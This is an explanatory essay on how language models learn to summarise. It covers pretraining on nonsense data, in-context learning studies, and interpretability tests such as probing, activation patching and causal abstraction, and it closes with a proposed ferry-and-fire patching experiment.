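Imitating the style of summaries achieves the least. The same 2019 paper includes an encoder-decoder model, in which one network reads the article and another writes the summary. Both networks had already been trained on language, but the connections between them had not. After training the model on about 3,000 examples, the researchers gave it a story about a Boston man who sells snow by post. It wrote three short sentences, two of them with the "NEW:" label used in news bulletins, and stated that the company hoped to sell more than 30,000 bottles of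 snow. Bottles do not appear in the article. The model scored 2.3.

Judging by these scores, copying the opening seems almost sufficient, but it would fail on a forum post that makes its main point at the end. GPT-2 also did not learn this rule from next-token training, since its summaries often focused on the end of the article. That could also be a shortcut that favours recent words.

### Pretraining on nonsense

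The most striking evidence for the power of copying comes from *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?* (Krishna, Bigham and Lipton, 2021), which examines how much a model's initial training, or pretraining, has to do with language. The experiment used T5-small, a Google encoder-decoder with 60 million parameters that ordinarily learns by filling gaps in real text. Krishna and colleagues instead started from random parameters and pretrained the model on 100,000 pairs of nonsense documents and "summaries".

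Their vocabulary was 5,000 three-letter strings such as "aaa", "baa" and "caa". Each sentence was a random sequence of 5 to 15 of them. To make the summaries, the team studied real ones and picked out simple operations that a program could do, such as copying every sentence that contains a keyword or reporting the largest number. Each nonsense summary combined three of these operations. The team then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on real summaries from four datasets. For comparison, they also fine-tuned three other models: one with no pretraining, one pretrained on the same operations applied to Wikipedia text, and ordinary T5-small.

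| ROUGE-1 after fine-tuning | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum (news) | Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | Rotowire (basketball) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 9.86 | 15.49 | 10.17 | 4.02 |
| Nonsense | 35.23 | 20.36 | 15.72 | 39.10 |
| Same operations on Wikipedia text | 34.06 | 22.27 | 19.16 | 38.57 |
| Ordinary T5-small | 39.38 | 29.18 | 24.73 | 37.50 |

Pretraining on nonsense gave, on average, 95% of the gain from ordinary pretraining on the two datasets with long summaries, CNN/Daily Mail and Rotowire, and 37% on the two with short summaries. For news alone, represented by CNN/Daily Mail, the figure was lower, at 86%. The 95% average is higher because the nonsense model beat ordinary T5-small on Rotowire, where the task is to turn a table of basketball statistics into a match report.

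Krishna and colleagues traced much of the benefit of pretraining for summarising news to copying. In one pretraining task, borrowed from earlier work, the model saw a document with a stretch of words hidden and had to write out the whole document. The hidden words were random and so impossible to predict, which meant the model could learn little except how to copy the rest. Pretraining on this task alone raised its score on CNN and Daily Mail to 34.50. When the model had to write only the hidden words, it scored 10.15, about the same as with no pretraining. Pretraining the model to put shuffled sentences back in order gave a score of 28.63 when it had to write the sentences out, but 7.24 when it only had to give their numbers.

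Results from an older design, the pointer-generator, support the same conclusion. This model has a built-in mechanism for copying words from its source. It scored 29.68 with no pretraining and 29.82 with nonsense pretraining. The nonsense seems to have taught T5-small something that was already built into the pointer-generator.

But not every kind of copying helped. T5-small scored 9.28 after practising copying only the first sentence, and 23.34 after practising finding and copying several marked sentences, in any order. The second task is closer to summarising because the model has to search a document for the parts it needs.

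Krishna and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of pretraining may come from a better starting point for later training rather than from knowledge of language. The gap between pretraining on nonsense and on real text looks larger in next-token loss, which they measured on the reference summaries. On CNN and Daily Mail, the loss was 4.92 with no pretraining, 3.18 with nonsense and 1.71 for ordinary T5-small. Nonsense therefore achieved 54% of ordinary pretraining's reduction in loss, compared with 86% of its gain in ROUGE-1. On XSum, it achieved 20% of the reduction in loss. Judged by loss, which next-token training minimises, real text taught the model a great deal that practice at copying did not, although much of that may be ordinary English grammar and vocabulary.

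The experiment also has limited bearing on how a next-token predictor summarises when prompted with "TL;DR:". All the models were encoder-decoders fine-tuned on thousands of real summaries, including 10,000 from CNN and Daily Mail, and they could have learned the relation between text and summary at that stage. The experiment didn't test whether they could summarise from a cue alone, and a model that had read only nonsense could not have responded in English without fine-tuning. The result is still good evidence that a respectable ROUGE score requires little knowledge of language from pretraining.

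### Summarising after 3,000 examples

A model pretrained on next-token prediction needs far fewer examples to learn to summarise. "Sample Efficient Text Summarization Using a Single Pre-Trained Transformer" (2019) trained its main language model on just under 3,000 examples, or 1% of the training data. Each example was a single sequence containing an article, a separator and a summary. The model scored 13.1 on ROUGE-2, compared with 2.3 for the encoder-decoder trained on the same examples. For the Boston snow story, it correctly wrote that Kyle Waring would post six pounds of snow in an insulated box, but would not send it to people in New England.

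The encoder-decoder was also pretrained on next-token prediction, so knowledge of English cannot explain the difference. *Sample Efficient Text Summarization Using a Single Pre-Trained Transformer* attributes the difference to attention. In the language model, a single network read the article and wrote the summary, and next-token training had already taught it to use earlier text when predicting later text. The encoder-decoder had to learn from scratch the attention that links the summary to the article.

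A built-in copying mechanism did not make up for a lack of pretraining. A small transformer with such a mechanism, trained from scratch on the same 1% of the data, scored 2.5, and with five times as much data it reached 5.1. The pretrained language model also copied less. In its summaries, 27% of ten-word runs came straight from the article, compared with 70% for a pointer-generator trained on the full dataset.

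This is a problem for the claim that copying is all a summariser needs from pretraining. Next-token training on Wikipedia evidently gave the model most of what it needed to draw on an article, and 3,000 examples were enough to direct that ability towards summaries. But the ability could be a general tendency to look back for relevant words, not one specific to summarising. The model also still scored lower than the article's first three sentences used as a summary, so its score is little evidence that it could recognise what mattered.

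### Repeated templates in the training text

Surface patterns may also explain how a model picks up a task from demonstrations. Ordinary documents rarely contain lists of worked examples, but they do repeat themselves in looser ways. A medical report might contain the phrase "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a sentence later, "Infant mortality in 2013". *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls such pairs parallel structures and suggests that models develop in-context learning by training on them. A model that uses the earlier phrase to predict the later one is doing something like learning from an example.

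Chen and colleagues found these pairs by giving GPT-2 one small training update on phrases from earlier in a document and checking whether this improved its prediction of a later phrase. If it did, the phrases probably followed a common pattern. They then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued to train GPT-2 models of four sizes on the damaged text.

They tested the models on nine short tasks with words and symbols, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying the last word of a list. None involved summarising. Each prompt contained between 64 and 128 demonstrations, and they measured how far accuracy exceeded random guessing. Damaging the parallel structures reduced this margin by 51%, while damaging the same number of random tokens reduced it by about 2%. When they left exact repetitions intact and damaged only the looser parallels, the margin still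 fell by 38%.

This does not clearly support the surface view. Some of the parallels are simple, such as a line break followed by a year, but others require knowledge, such as a basketball player's name followed by his position. In the version that left exact repetitions in the training text, accuracy at copying still fell by 82%. The models seem to have learned something that carries over from one kind of pattern to another, which a set of separate templates would not do.

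Chen and colleagues also checked whether the damage had affected the models' ability to do the tasks or only their ability to tell from demonstrations which task to do. They fine-tuned each model on 128 examples per task and retested it. The largest model reached 62.4% after training on text with damaged parallels and 62.1% after training on text with random damage. The models had kept the ability to do the tasks and had mainly lost the ability to identify them from the prompt. This would make repeated templates a plausible source of GPT-3's improvement at summarising with five demonstrations. They explain less about a bare "TL;DR:", which comes with no earlier pair to imitate.

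## The view that the prompt selects existing skills

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, damaging the training text left GPT-2 able to do tasks but much worse at working out from demonstrations which task to do. These seem to be separate abilities, so a middle position is possible. On this view, next-token training builds general skills, such as copying, paraphrasing, tracking topics and shortening, because they help a model predict many kinds of text. A cue like "TL;DR:" then selects a combination of these skills. The model represents which task it is doing, but it need not have a single representation of what a summary is.

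### Locating a task

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argued that examples in a prompt mostly help GPT-3 locate a task it has already learned. A few translated sentences can't teach anyone French, so a model that translates must have learned the vocabulary and grammar in training. If the examples only indicate that a translation should come next, a clear prompt without examples should work about as well.

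"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models: Beyond the Few-Shot Paradigm" (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) reports a test of this view in which two versions of GPT-3 translated French into English. The translations were scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The paper's prompt was just "French:", the phrase to translate, and "English:". On the larger model it scored 33.3, compared with 27.9 for a prompt in OpenAI's original format with ten example translations. Adding ten examples to the new prompt raised its score only to 33.4. Adding one lowered it to 27.6, apparently because GPT-3 treated the example and the phrase to translate as parts of the same story.

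This evidence is weak and comes from a single task. On the smaller model, the original format with ten demonstrations scored higher, at 25.1 compared with 23.5. OpenAI had also reported a score of 38.3 with 64 demonstrations, but Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test.

They call a phrase a "signifier" if it triggers a learned behaviour without explaining how to carry it out, and "TL;DR:" fits that description well. The idea would also explain why GPT-3 wrote much better news summaries after seeing five examples. Five pairs of article and summary are probably too few to teach a model what matters in a sixth article, but they are enough to show that the task is to write a short news summary.

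### Demonstrations with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave six models, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, prompts containing 16 demonstrations. Normally each demonstration pairs an input with its correct label, such as an enthusiastic film review with "positive". Min and colleagues replaced every label with one drawn at random from the possible answers. Across 26 datasets, this lowered scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

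Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the input. Removing the pairing of inputs and labels altogether made the demonstrations about as useful as none, or worse. The models evidently used the demonstrations to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the format. They had already learned to associate praise with "positive" during training.

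Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the mapping from inputs to labels. There were exceptions, such as one 6-billion-parameter model whose classification score fell by nearly 10 points when every label was wrong.

None of these tasks required the model to write anything. The equivalent test for summarising would pair each article in the prompt with a summary of a different article. Min and colleagues guessed that correct outputs might be unnecessary for open-ended writing too, but did not test this. They cite later work on multi-step reasoning, in which demonstrations containing the reasoning from a different problem made performance considerably worse. Mismatched summaries might well make summarising worse too, but this would not prove that models learn the relation between text and summary from demonstrations.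 The mismatch could also lead a model that only selects existing skills to select a task other than summarising.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that a model can use at once when given ordinary demonstrations. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task and applying what the model learned about it in training. Task learning means learning a new mapping from inputs to labels from the demonstrations. They isolated recognition by using random labels, and isolated learning by removing all instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so that "0" might mean "positive" in one prompt and "negative" in the next.

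They tested base models from three families on 16 classification datasets. Recognition appeared even in models with 350 million parameters, which beat guessing by about 5 to 10 points with eight demonstrations. Larger models and more demonstrations barely improved recognition, but both improved learning. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct English ones. Min and colleagues' result therefore held best for small models and few demonstrations.

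Later work has confirmed that task recognition and task learning are distinct abilities. Wang, Tang and colleagues found that they compete during training (*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, 2024). Yang, Cho and Inoue traced them to different attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, 2025). When they disabled the 3% of heads most involved in recognition, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. When they disabled the 3% most involved in learning, accuracy fell by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. The recognition heads also overlapped more across datasets than the learning heads did.

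Yang and colleagues included one task closer to summarising, in which the model wrote film reviews of up to 30 words that had to be positive or negative. While the model worked without demonstrations, they added the output of either the learning heads or the recognition heads to its activations. The learning heads improved the reviews much more, according to ratings by another language model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to open-ended writing having no short list of valid answers to recognise. Summarising has no such list either, so knowing which task is wanted may account for less of the performance there than in classification.

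Other results have complicated the 2022 and 2023 findings. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models descriptions of cats and dogs to label. When the eight demonstrations had a mix of labels, accuracy on dogs was between 51% and 86%, though three of the models were near chance. When all eight were labelled "cat", accuracy on dogs fell to 12% or less. When the labels were five nonsense words, the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%. Random labels may therefore do little harm because they still show the model every possible answer. Liu sees the nonsense result as evidence against Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, but a Bayesian who had seen only nonsense labels would also expect another one.

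Researchers disagree about whether small models can learn to reverse familiar labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) swapped labels consistently, so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive". With eight such demonstrations, an instruction-tuned Llama of 8 billion parameters followed the swapped labels on 52.6% of sentences from film reviews, about the rate expected from guessing. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with little more than a billion parameters, learned swapped labels on some classification tasks. If so, task learning is not confined to large models.

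### Combining skills

A model that could only select from a fixed list of tasks would fail at anything new. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, propose that models can also chain tasks together. If one task turns an input x into an intermediate text z, and another turns z into an output y, the probability of y under the combined task is

p(y | x) = Σ_z p₂(y | z) × p₁(z | x)

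In summarising, x could be an article, z a list of its main points and y a short paragraph. Even twenty skills, used in ordered sequences of three with repeats allowed, would give 8,000 combinations.

Li and colleagues tested classification with Meta's Llama 2. They replaced each label with an arbitrary word, creating tasks that the model had almost certainly never seen. With 32 demonstrations, the largest model scored above 80% on average, so it was not just selecting a task from its training. But when they instead used a fixed rule to alter the reviews that the model had to classify, it did no better than guessing, although a simple statistical classifier learned a little from the same examples. They infer that the model handled the arbitrary labels by combining a familiar task, judging the review, with a simple renaming of the answer.

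Their direct evidence for combination is modest. Over 500 random renamings, the model's score on the renaming alone correlated with its score on the full task at only 0.34 to 0.42. The model's failure on altered reviews also doesn't rule out a general ability to learn, since the alteration made its knowledge of English useless.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for signs that models combine simpler skills during training. They tracked when models learned simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and combinations of them, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Copying appeared first, and the order was similar across four families of models. In 54 of 76 cases, a model mastered the combination no earlier than its parts. In the other 22, it passed the test for the combination before passing the test for at least one part. Those 22 cases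 are some evidence against the view, though they may reflect how the researchers measured mastery. The tests did not include summarising.

### Three requests for a summary

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) also holds that context selects among patterns learned in training. If so, a familiar request such as "please summarise this" should work well, different wordings should produce similar summaries, and demonstrations should mainly affect length and style. But a model that fully represents how texts relate to their summaries would handle familiar requests equally well, so success on them doesn't favour either view.

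An unfamiliar request is more informative. Suppose an article describes a strike that ended when the union accepted an offer it had rejected in March, and the user asks the model to "keep only what the losing side would regret". The model has to identify the losing side, infer what its members would regret, find the relevant details and state them briefly. If it is combining existing skills, it should succeed when it can do each step separately, and its failures should be traceable to a step it does poorly. It might also produce an ordinary summary, because that is by far the most common kind of text to follow an article and a request to shorten it. A model that instead represented the relation between a text and its summary, with an adjustable standard for what matters, should be able to apply almost any standard it could interpret.

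The user could also invent a word, "glim", and define it only by examples. Under the selection view, a few examples should be enough if each glim is a one-sentence account of how the story ended, because the model can match them to a task it already does. If a glim is instead every sentence with an even number of words, the view predicts that the model will learn slowly or drift towards the most similar task it already knows.

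Even if the model produced good glims, it might not have worked out the rule. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four instruction-tuned models 100 or 200 examples of artificial rules, such as one requiring two out of three attributes to have certain values. The models classified 67% to 83% of new cases correctly. When the researchers asked the models to state the rule and applied their answers to the same cases, accuracy fell to between 50% and 63%, where 50% is chance. The stated rules usually included nearly every attribute, relevant or not. These results would fit models that had no unified representation of the rule, but the models may have had one they could not put into words.

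### Degrees and kinds of understanding

Some philosophers reject the choice between understanding a task and merely imitating it. In *From Task Structures to World Models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which consists of certain abilities. They ask how far this knowledge includes the kind of structured world models that cognitive scientists attribute to people, and suggest that the answer depends on a trade-off between the resources such models require and the demands of the task. Summarising an ordinary news article demands little, because the article states what happened. Working out what a defeated union would regret demands more, because it requires some grasp of what the union's members wanted.

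Beckmann and Queloz distinguish kinds of understanding by the mechanisms behind them. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects different signs of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding when it tracks facts and how they change, and principled understanding when it uses a compact mechanism in place of a collection of separate facts. A model might recognise many phrasings of a request to summarise, and track who did what in the article, without having a compact mechanism for deciding what belongs in the summary. It would then understand much that is relevant to summarising, but not the principle that makes a summary good.

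### Whether selecting the right skills is a task model

One objection is that a language model that selects and combines the right skills thereby has a model of the task. Similarly, a cook who combines breaking, beating and frying eggs can make an omelette. A task model, as defined here, need not sit in one place or be used only for summarising. If a combination of skills reliably identifies what matters in many kinds of text, and the output depends on it, the combination is a task model.

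But not every combination of skills would qualify. A model could combine two skills by copying an article's opening and rephrasing it more briefly, without regard to what matters in the article. Whether a combination carries the text-summary relation depends on how it selects content, which the usual list of skills leaves vague. Shortening, for instance, requires choosing what to leave out. If the model chooses by where content appears in the text, shortening is a surface pattern. But if it chooses by importance, the shortening skill already contains a representation of salience, and the middle position has only moved the disputed part of the task model into one of the component skills.

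A combination of existing skills may differ from a single representation of the task. A model that represented how a summary relates to its text could use that representation to judge summaries as well as write them, whereas skills that the prompt selects for writing summaries might not be available for judging them.

The view also risks becoming impossible to disprove, because with a large enough stock of skills, one could describe any success as selection and any failure as a missing skill. Pan and colleagues concede that even what they call task learning might be an advanced form of task recognition, in which the model matches new patterns to concepts from its training. To make the view testable, its defenders need to specify the skills in advance and measure them separately, as Li and colleagues did with renaming. In the strike example, they would test whether a model can identify the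 losing side and infer its regrets before asking it for the summary.

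## What evidence would decide between the views

All three views predict that a capable language model will usually write a sound summary of an ordinary news article, so such summaries can't decide between them. The views differ on four other questions.

| Question | Task model | Surface patterns | Selected skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the summary follow when surface patterns point elsewhere? | What matters in the article | The surface patterns | What matters, if one of the skills tracks it |
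| Does the model have an internal state for the task, and use it? | Yes | No, or none that affects the content | Yes, to select the skills |
| Is next-token training enough to produce that state? | Yes | No, it produces shortcuts | Yes |
| Does the state carry the text-summary relation? | Yes | No | It may carry only task identity |

Several kinds of test can help answer these questions, some much stronger than others. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, ranks evidence about a model's internals in four levels. From lowest to highest, they are success at the task, information that a researcher can read from the activations, activations that change the output, and effects that carry over to new settings. Evidence at one level does not establish the next.

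### Altered inputs

The simplest test is to alter an article so that a model that has learned to summarise and a model that uses a shortcut would produce different summaries. If a story about a ferry running aground opens with three sentences about the weather, a model that copies the opening will produce a summary about the weather. A researcher can also mention a minor character more often than the main one to detect a model that relies on frequency, or put the main event in the middle to detect one that favours recent words.

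Passing an altered test rules out only the shortcuts that the alteration was designed to catch. Failure is also ambiguous, because a base model may only be imitating careless forum users. Researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to tell whether it hasn't learned how a summary relates to its source text, or has learned this but isn't applying it.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. To test whether the activations encode which sentences are important, researchers could label each sentence in a set of articles as important or unimportant and record the activation at the end of each one. They would then train a probe on some of the articles and test it on the rest.

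A probe's high accuracy might mean that the activations represent importance, or that they preserve everything in the input and a powerful probe computed importance from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for the second possibility. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. Because the tags were random, a probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which tag.

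Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on random tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in an activation, scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the linear probe's accuracy is much better evidence about ELMo.

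Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model itself. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the study, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative measure that reflects both how accurately a probe extracts a property and how hard the property is to extract.

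For summarising news, the most obvious confounder is position, because a probe could score well just by detecting which sentences come early. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in activations from written chains of reasoning, using a control that shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. A news version would shuffle the labels among the first sentences of different articles, then among the second sentences, and so on. The control probe could still learn that first sentences tend to be important, so any advantage of the real probe would have to come from something other than position. In the reasoning experiment, all 50 main probes outperformed this control.

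Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, since a model may contain information it never uses. One way to test for use is to remove the information and see whether the output gets worse. If a linear probe reads importance along a direction w, a researcher can remove that direction from an activation h:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Amnesic probing removes information from a model's internal representations and checks whether the output changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that if the output doesn't change, the model may still use the information, because it may hold another copy elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) likewise argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information. If the output gets worse, the removal may have damaged something else.

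### Patching and causal mediation

Patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with factual recall. A researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one, and let the run continue. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less, the activation carried information about the landmark and later layers used it. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the model handles that information.

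Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause according to the routes it takes. Changing the landmark in the prompt affects many activations at once, and together they produce the total effect on the answer. Patching one activation shows how the answer would change if the landmark had changed for that part of the model alone. This change is the indirect effect through that part.

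Patching only detects activations that process the difference between the two prompts. If the prompts ask which city and which country the Colosseum is in, patching finds where the model processes the question rather than the landmark. For summarising, two prompts with the same article but different cues would show where the model represents which task to do. To find where it represents what is important in an article, the prompts need the same cue and articles in which different things are important.

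The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from a working run into a failing one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a failing run into a working one tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the output needs both of two components, damaging either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't fix it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one fixes the output, but damaging only one doesn't break it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70% of what the original had contributed, so damaging a component may have little effect even when the component is important.

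Researchers can patch part of an activation, such as its component along one direction, but the results can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) used a search method to find directions in GPT-2 XL that seemed to store facts. Patching along these directions very often changed the fact the model recalled, but replacing the layer's entire output did not. If the model normally used those directions to recall the fact, replacing the entire output should have changed it too.

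### Transfer across wording, subject and language

An activation that changes the output for one prompt might depend on that prompt's wording, but a task model has to work across different wordings. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested for this dependence on wording in one-word tasks such as giving antonyms. They used function vectors, which are sums of attention-head outputs that make a model perform a task when added to its activations.

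In one example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had to respond to "salty" after a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations. A function vector taken from English antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One taken from French examples made the beginnings of French words more likely, and one taken from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The vectors evidently carried the format of their source as well as the task. Vectors from a different set of attention heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from, though their effects were usually smaller when the formats matched.

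Shan tested transfer between numbers and letters in an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Shan subtracted the model's activation when asked for the next number from its activation when asked for the previous number, then added the difference to its activation when asked for the next letter. This shifted the model towards giving the previous letter, but it was the only one of 36 planned combinations to pass both rounds of testing. Many of the others dropped out because the model did the tasks too poorly for this intervention to be worth trying.

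Shan's controls would also work in a test of summarising. They included the difference for the wrong operation, 32 random changes of the same size, and dummy patches that should have no effect. With these controls, a researcher could check whether a state taken from a "TL;DR:" prompt still works after "please summarise this", on an unfamiliar subject, or on a French translation of the article.

### Errors that match the internal state

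If a model represents something and uses the representation, a wrong representation should cause a particular mistake. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) includes this idea in its three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform the task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

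Harding gives the example of a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher would change the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while keeping the outputs of probes for other properties the same. If the explanation is right, the model should then rate the sentence as more grammatical. Harding acknowledges that nobody can check every other property, so researchers have to choose which ones to control for.

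Some philosophers don't use misrepresentation as a criterion for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and that tying representation to a particular task makes the concept less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant for its own account of belief. But matching errors are useful evidence even if the definition of representation doesn't require them. A researcher might alter the activation that supposedly marks the main event. If the model then writes a fluent summary of the wrong event, the activation probably affected which event it chose. If the summary turns to gibberish, the change may only have broken the model.

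### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Patching can also test whether a model carries out a particular algorithm, an approach called causal abstraction. The researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate steps, such as "find the main event, then describe it", and a mapping from the model's activations to those steps. They then patch the activations mapped to one step and check whether the model's output changes as the algorithm's output would if that step changed.

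It has a weakness that philosophers had already found in accounts of computation. Some early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links its states to those of the computation. Critics argued that this made such claims trivial, and convinced many that stricter criteria were needed (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*).

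Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for neural networks in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some mapping makes the two match. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. Each activation then identifies the whole input, so a complicated enough mapping can itself work out what the algorithm would do and choose a new activation that makes the network do the same.

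In practice, a network can match the proposed algorithm even if it cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With flexible mappings, language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, matched the algorithm 100% of the time.

Restricting the mapping restores much of the test's value. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear mappings where there is reason to believe the model stores the relevant information linearly. They also found that a flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used names absent from the mapping's training data, so testing on new material is another safeguard.

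However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even linear mappings can mislead. They imagine adding a neuron to an English language model that registers whether a sentence's subject is male or female but connects to nothing. Another direction in the model controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear mapping can combine the two, so that patching from "the woman" to "the man" changes the verb. The model would then appear to choose verbs by gender, although it doesn't. They found similar false features in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a match under patching is necessary but not sufficient for a claim about a model's algorithm.

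The safest approach is to begin with no learned mapping at all, and patch whole activations at a layer and position chosen in advance.

### An experiment with two versions of an article

These methods could be combined in a test of summarising. Suppose two versions of a short article about the invented town of Port Ellis both say that a ferry ran aground on Monday and a fire broke out on Tuesday. The ferry version ends, "The grounding killed two people, and the fire delayed 900 others by a minute." The fire version swaps the words "grounding" and "fire" in that sentence.

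The two versions have the same sentence order and use each word the same number of times. A model that copied the opening or counted names would summarise them identically, and one that looked for the largest number would pick the wrong event in both. The experiment would need many such pairs, half of them with the deaths second, so that choosing the first event in the last sentence doesn't work. The reason an event matters should also vary, so that a model can't always find the right event by looking for a word like "killed".

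To score the model, a researcher could compare the probabilities it gives to two possible summaries, "In Port Ellis, a ferry ran aground" and "In Port Ellis, a fire broke out". Both are true of both versions, so the comparison concerns salience and not whether the source supports the claim. Let M be the log probability of the ferry summary minus that of the fire summary. The researcher runs the ferry version followed by "TL;DR:" and saves the activations at the cue in one layer. They then run the fire version with the same cue and patch in the saved activations. Barez and colleagues describe a standard measure of the result:

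recovery = (M after patching − M for fire version) / (M for ferry version − M for fire version)

If M is 2 for the ferry version, −3 for the fire version and 1 after patching, recovery is 4/5, or 80%. Both summaries begin with "In Port Ellis, a", so the patch can't succeed just by carrying over the next word.

| View | Without patching | After patching the ferry activation into the fire version |
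|---|---|---|
| Task model | The summaries report different events | The summary reports the ferry, and the effect survives changes of cue, subject and language |
| Surface patterns | The summaries report the same event | No consistent change |
| Selected skills | The events differ if a skill tracks importance | The event changes only if the patch reaches that skill |

A successful patch would make the model write a fluent, true summary of the less important event, which is the kind of matching error that Harding's criteria require. For comparison, the researcher could patch in activations from the same article followed by "Comments:". If that stops the model summarising, but the ferry patch does not change which event it summarises, the activations at that point probably encode which task to do but not which event is most important.

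A positive result would still leave some doubt, because the patched activation might carry only the word "ferry". To check, the researcher could patch activations at the end of the article, before any request, and then ask for the less important event. The model would be more likely to name the ferry if the patch carried only the word, and the fire if it marked the ferry as important. This check could fail if the model works out what matters only after reading the request. The researcher could also ask the patched model which of the two summaries is better. If patching changes what the model writes but not how it judges, separate skills for writing and judging become more plausible than a single representation of the relation.

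A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model can still use information from the article as it writes and undo the effect of a patch at the cue. Patching more positions would help, but patching every position and layer from the swapped words onwards would replace one article with the other. The most persuasive result would therefore be a large change from a small patch. The recovery score would have to leave out pairs whose two versions the model treats alike, because the denominator would be close to zero. The researcher should still report the number of excluded pairs, since the surface view predicts many of them.

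To find out whether next-token training alone produces the state, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on a base model whose training text they can inspect for instruction data. They should also run it on a copy of that model with random parameters, where they would expect no effect.

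## What the summaries themselves show

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) studied what language models treat as important from their summaries alone. They asked 13 instruction-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to summarise the same documents in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. A shorter limit forces a model to leave more out, so if it keeps what matters most, the least important information should disappear first.

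### What goes first

The documents were 200 abstracts of medical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. People rarely summarise an abstract or a related-work section, so the models had probably seen few ready-made summaries of most of these texts. For each kind of document, the team compiled 10 to 21 questions that summaries tend to answer, such as what treatment a trial tested. A language model answered each question from the full document, and the team split its answer into separate claims. They then scored each summary on each question by the share of those claims that the summary supported.

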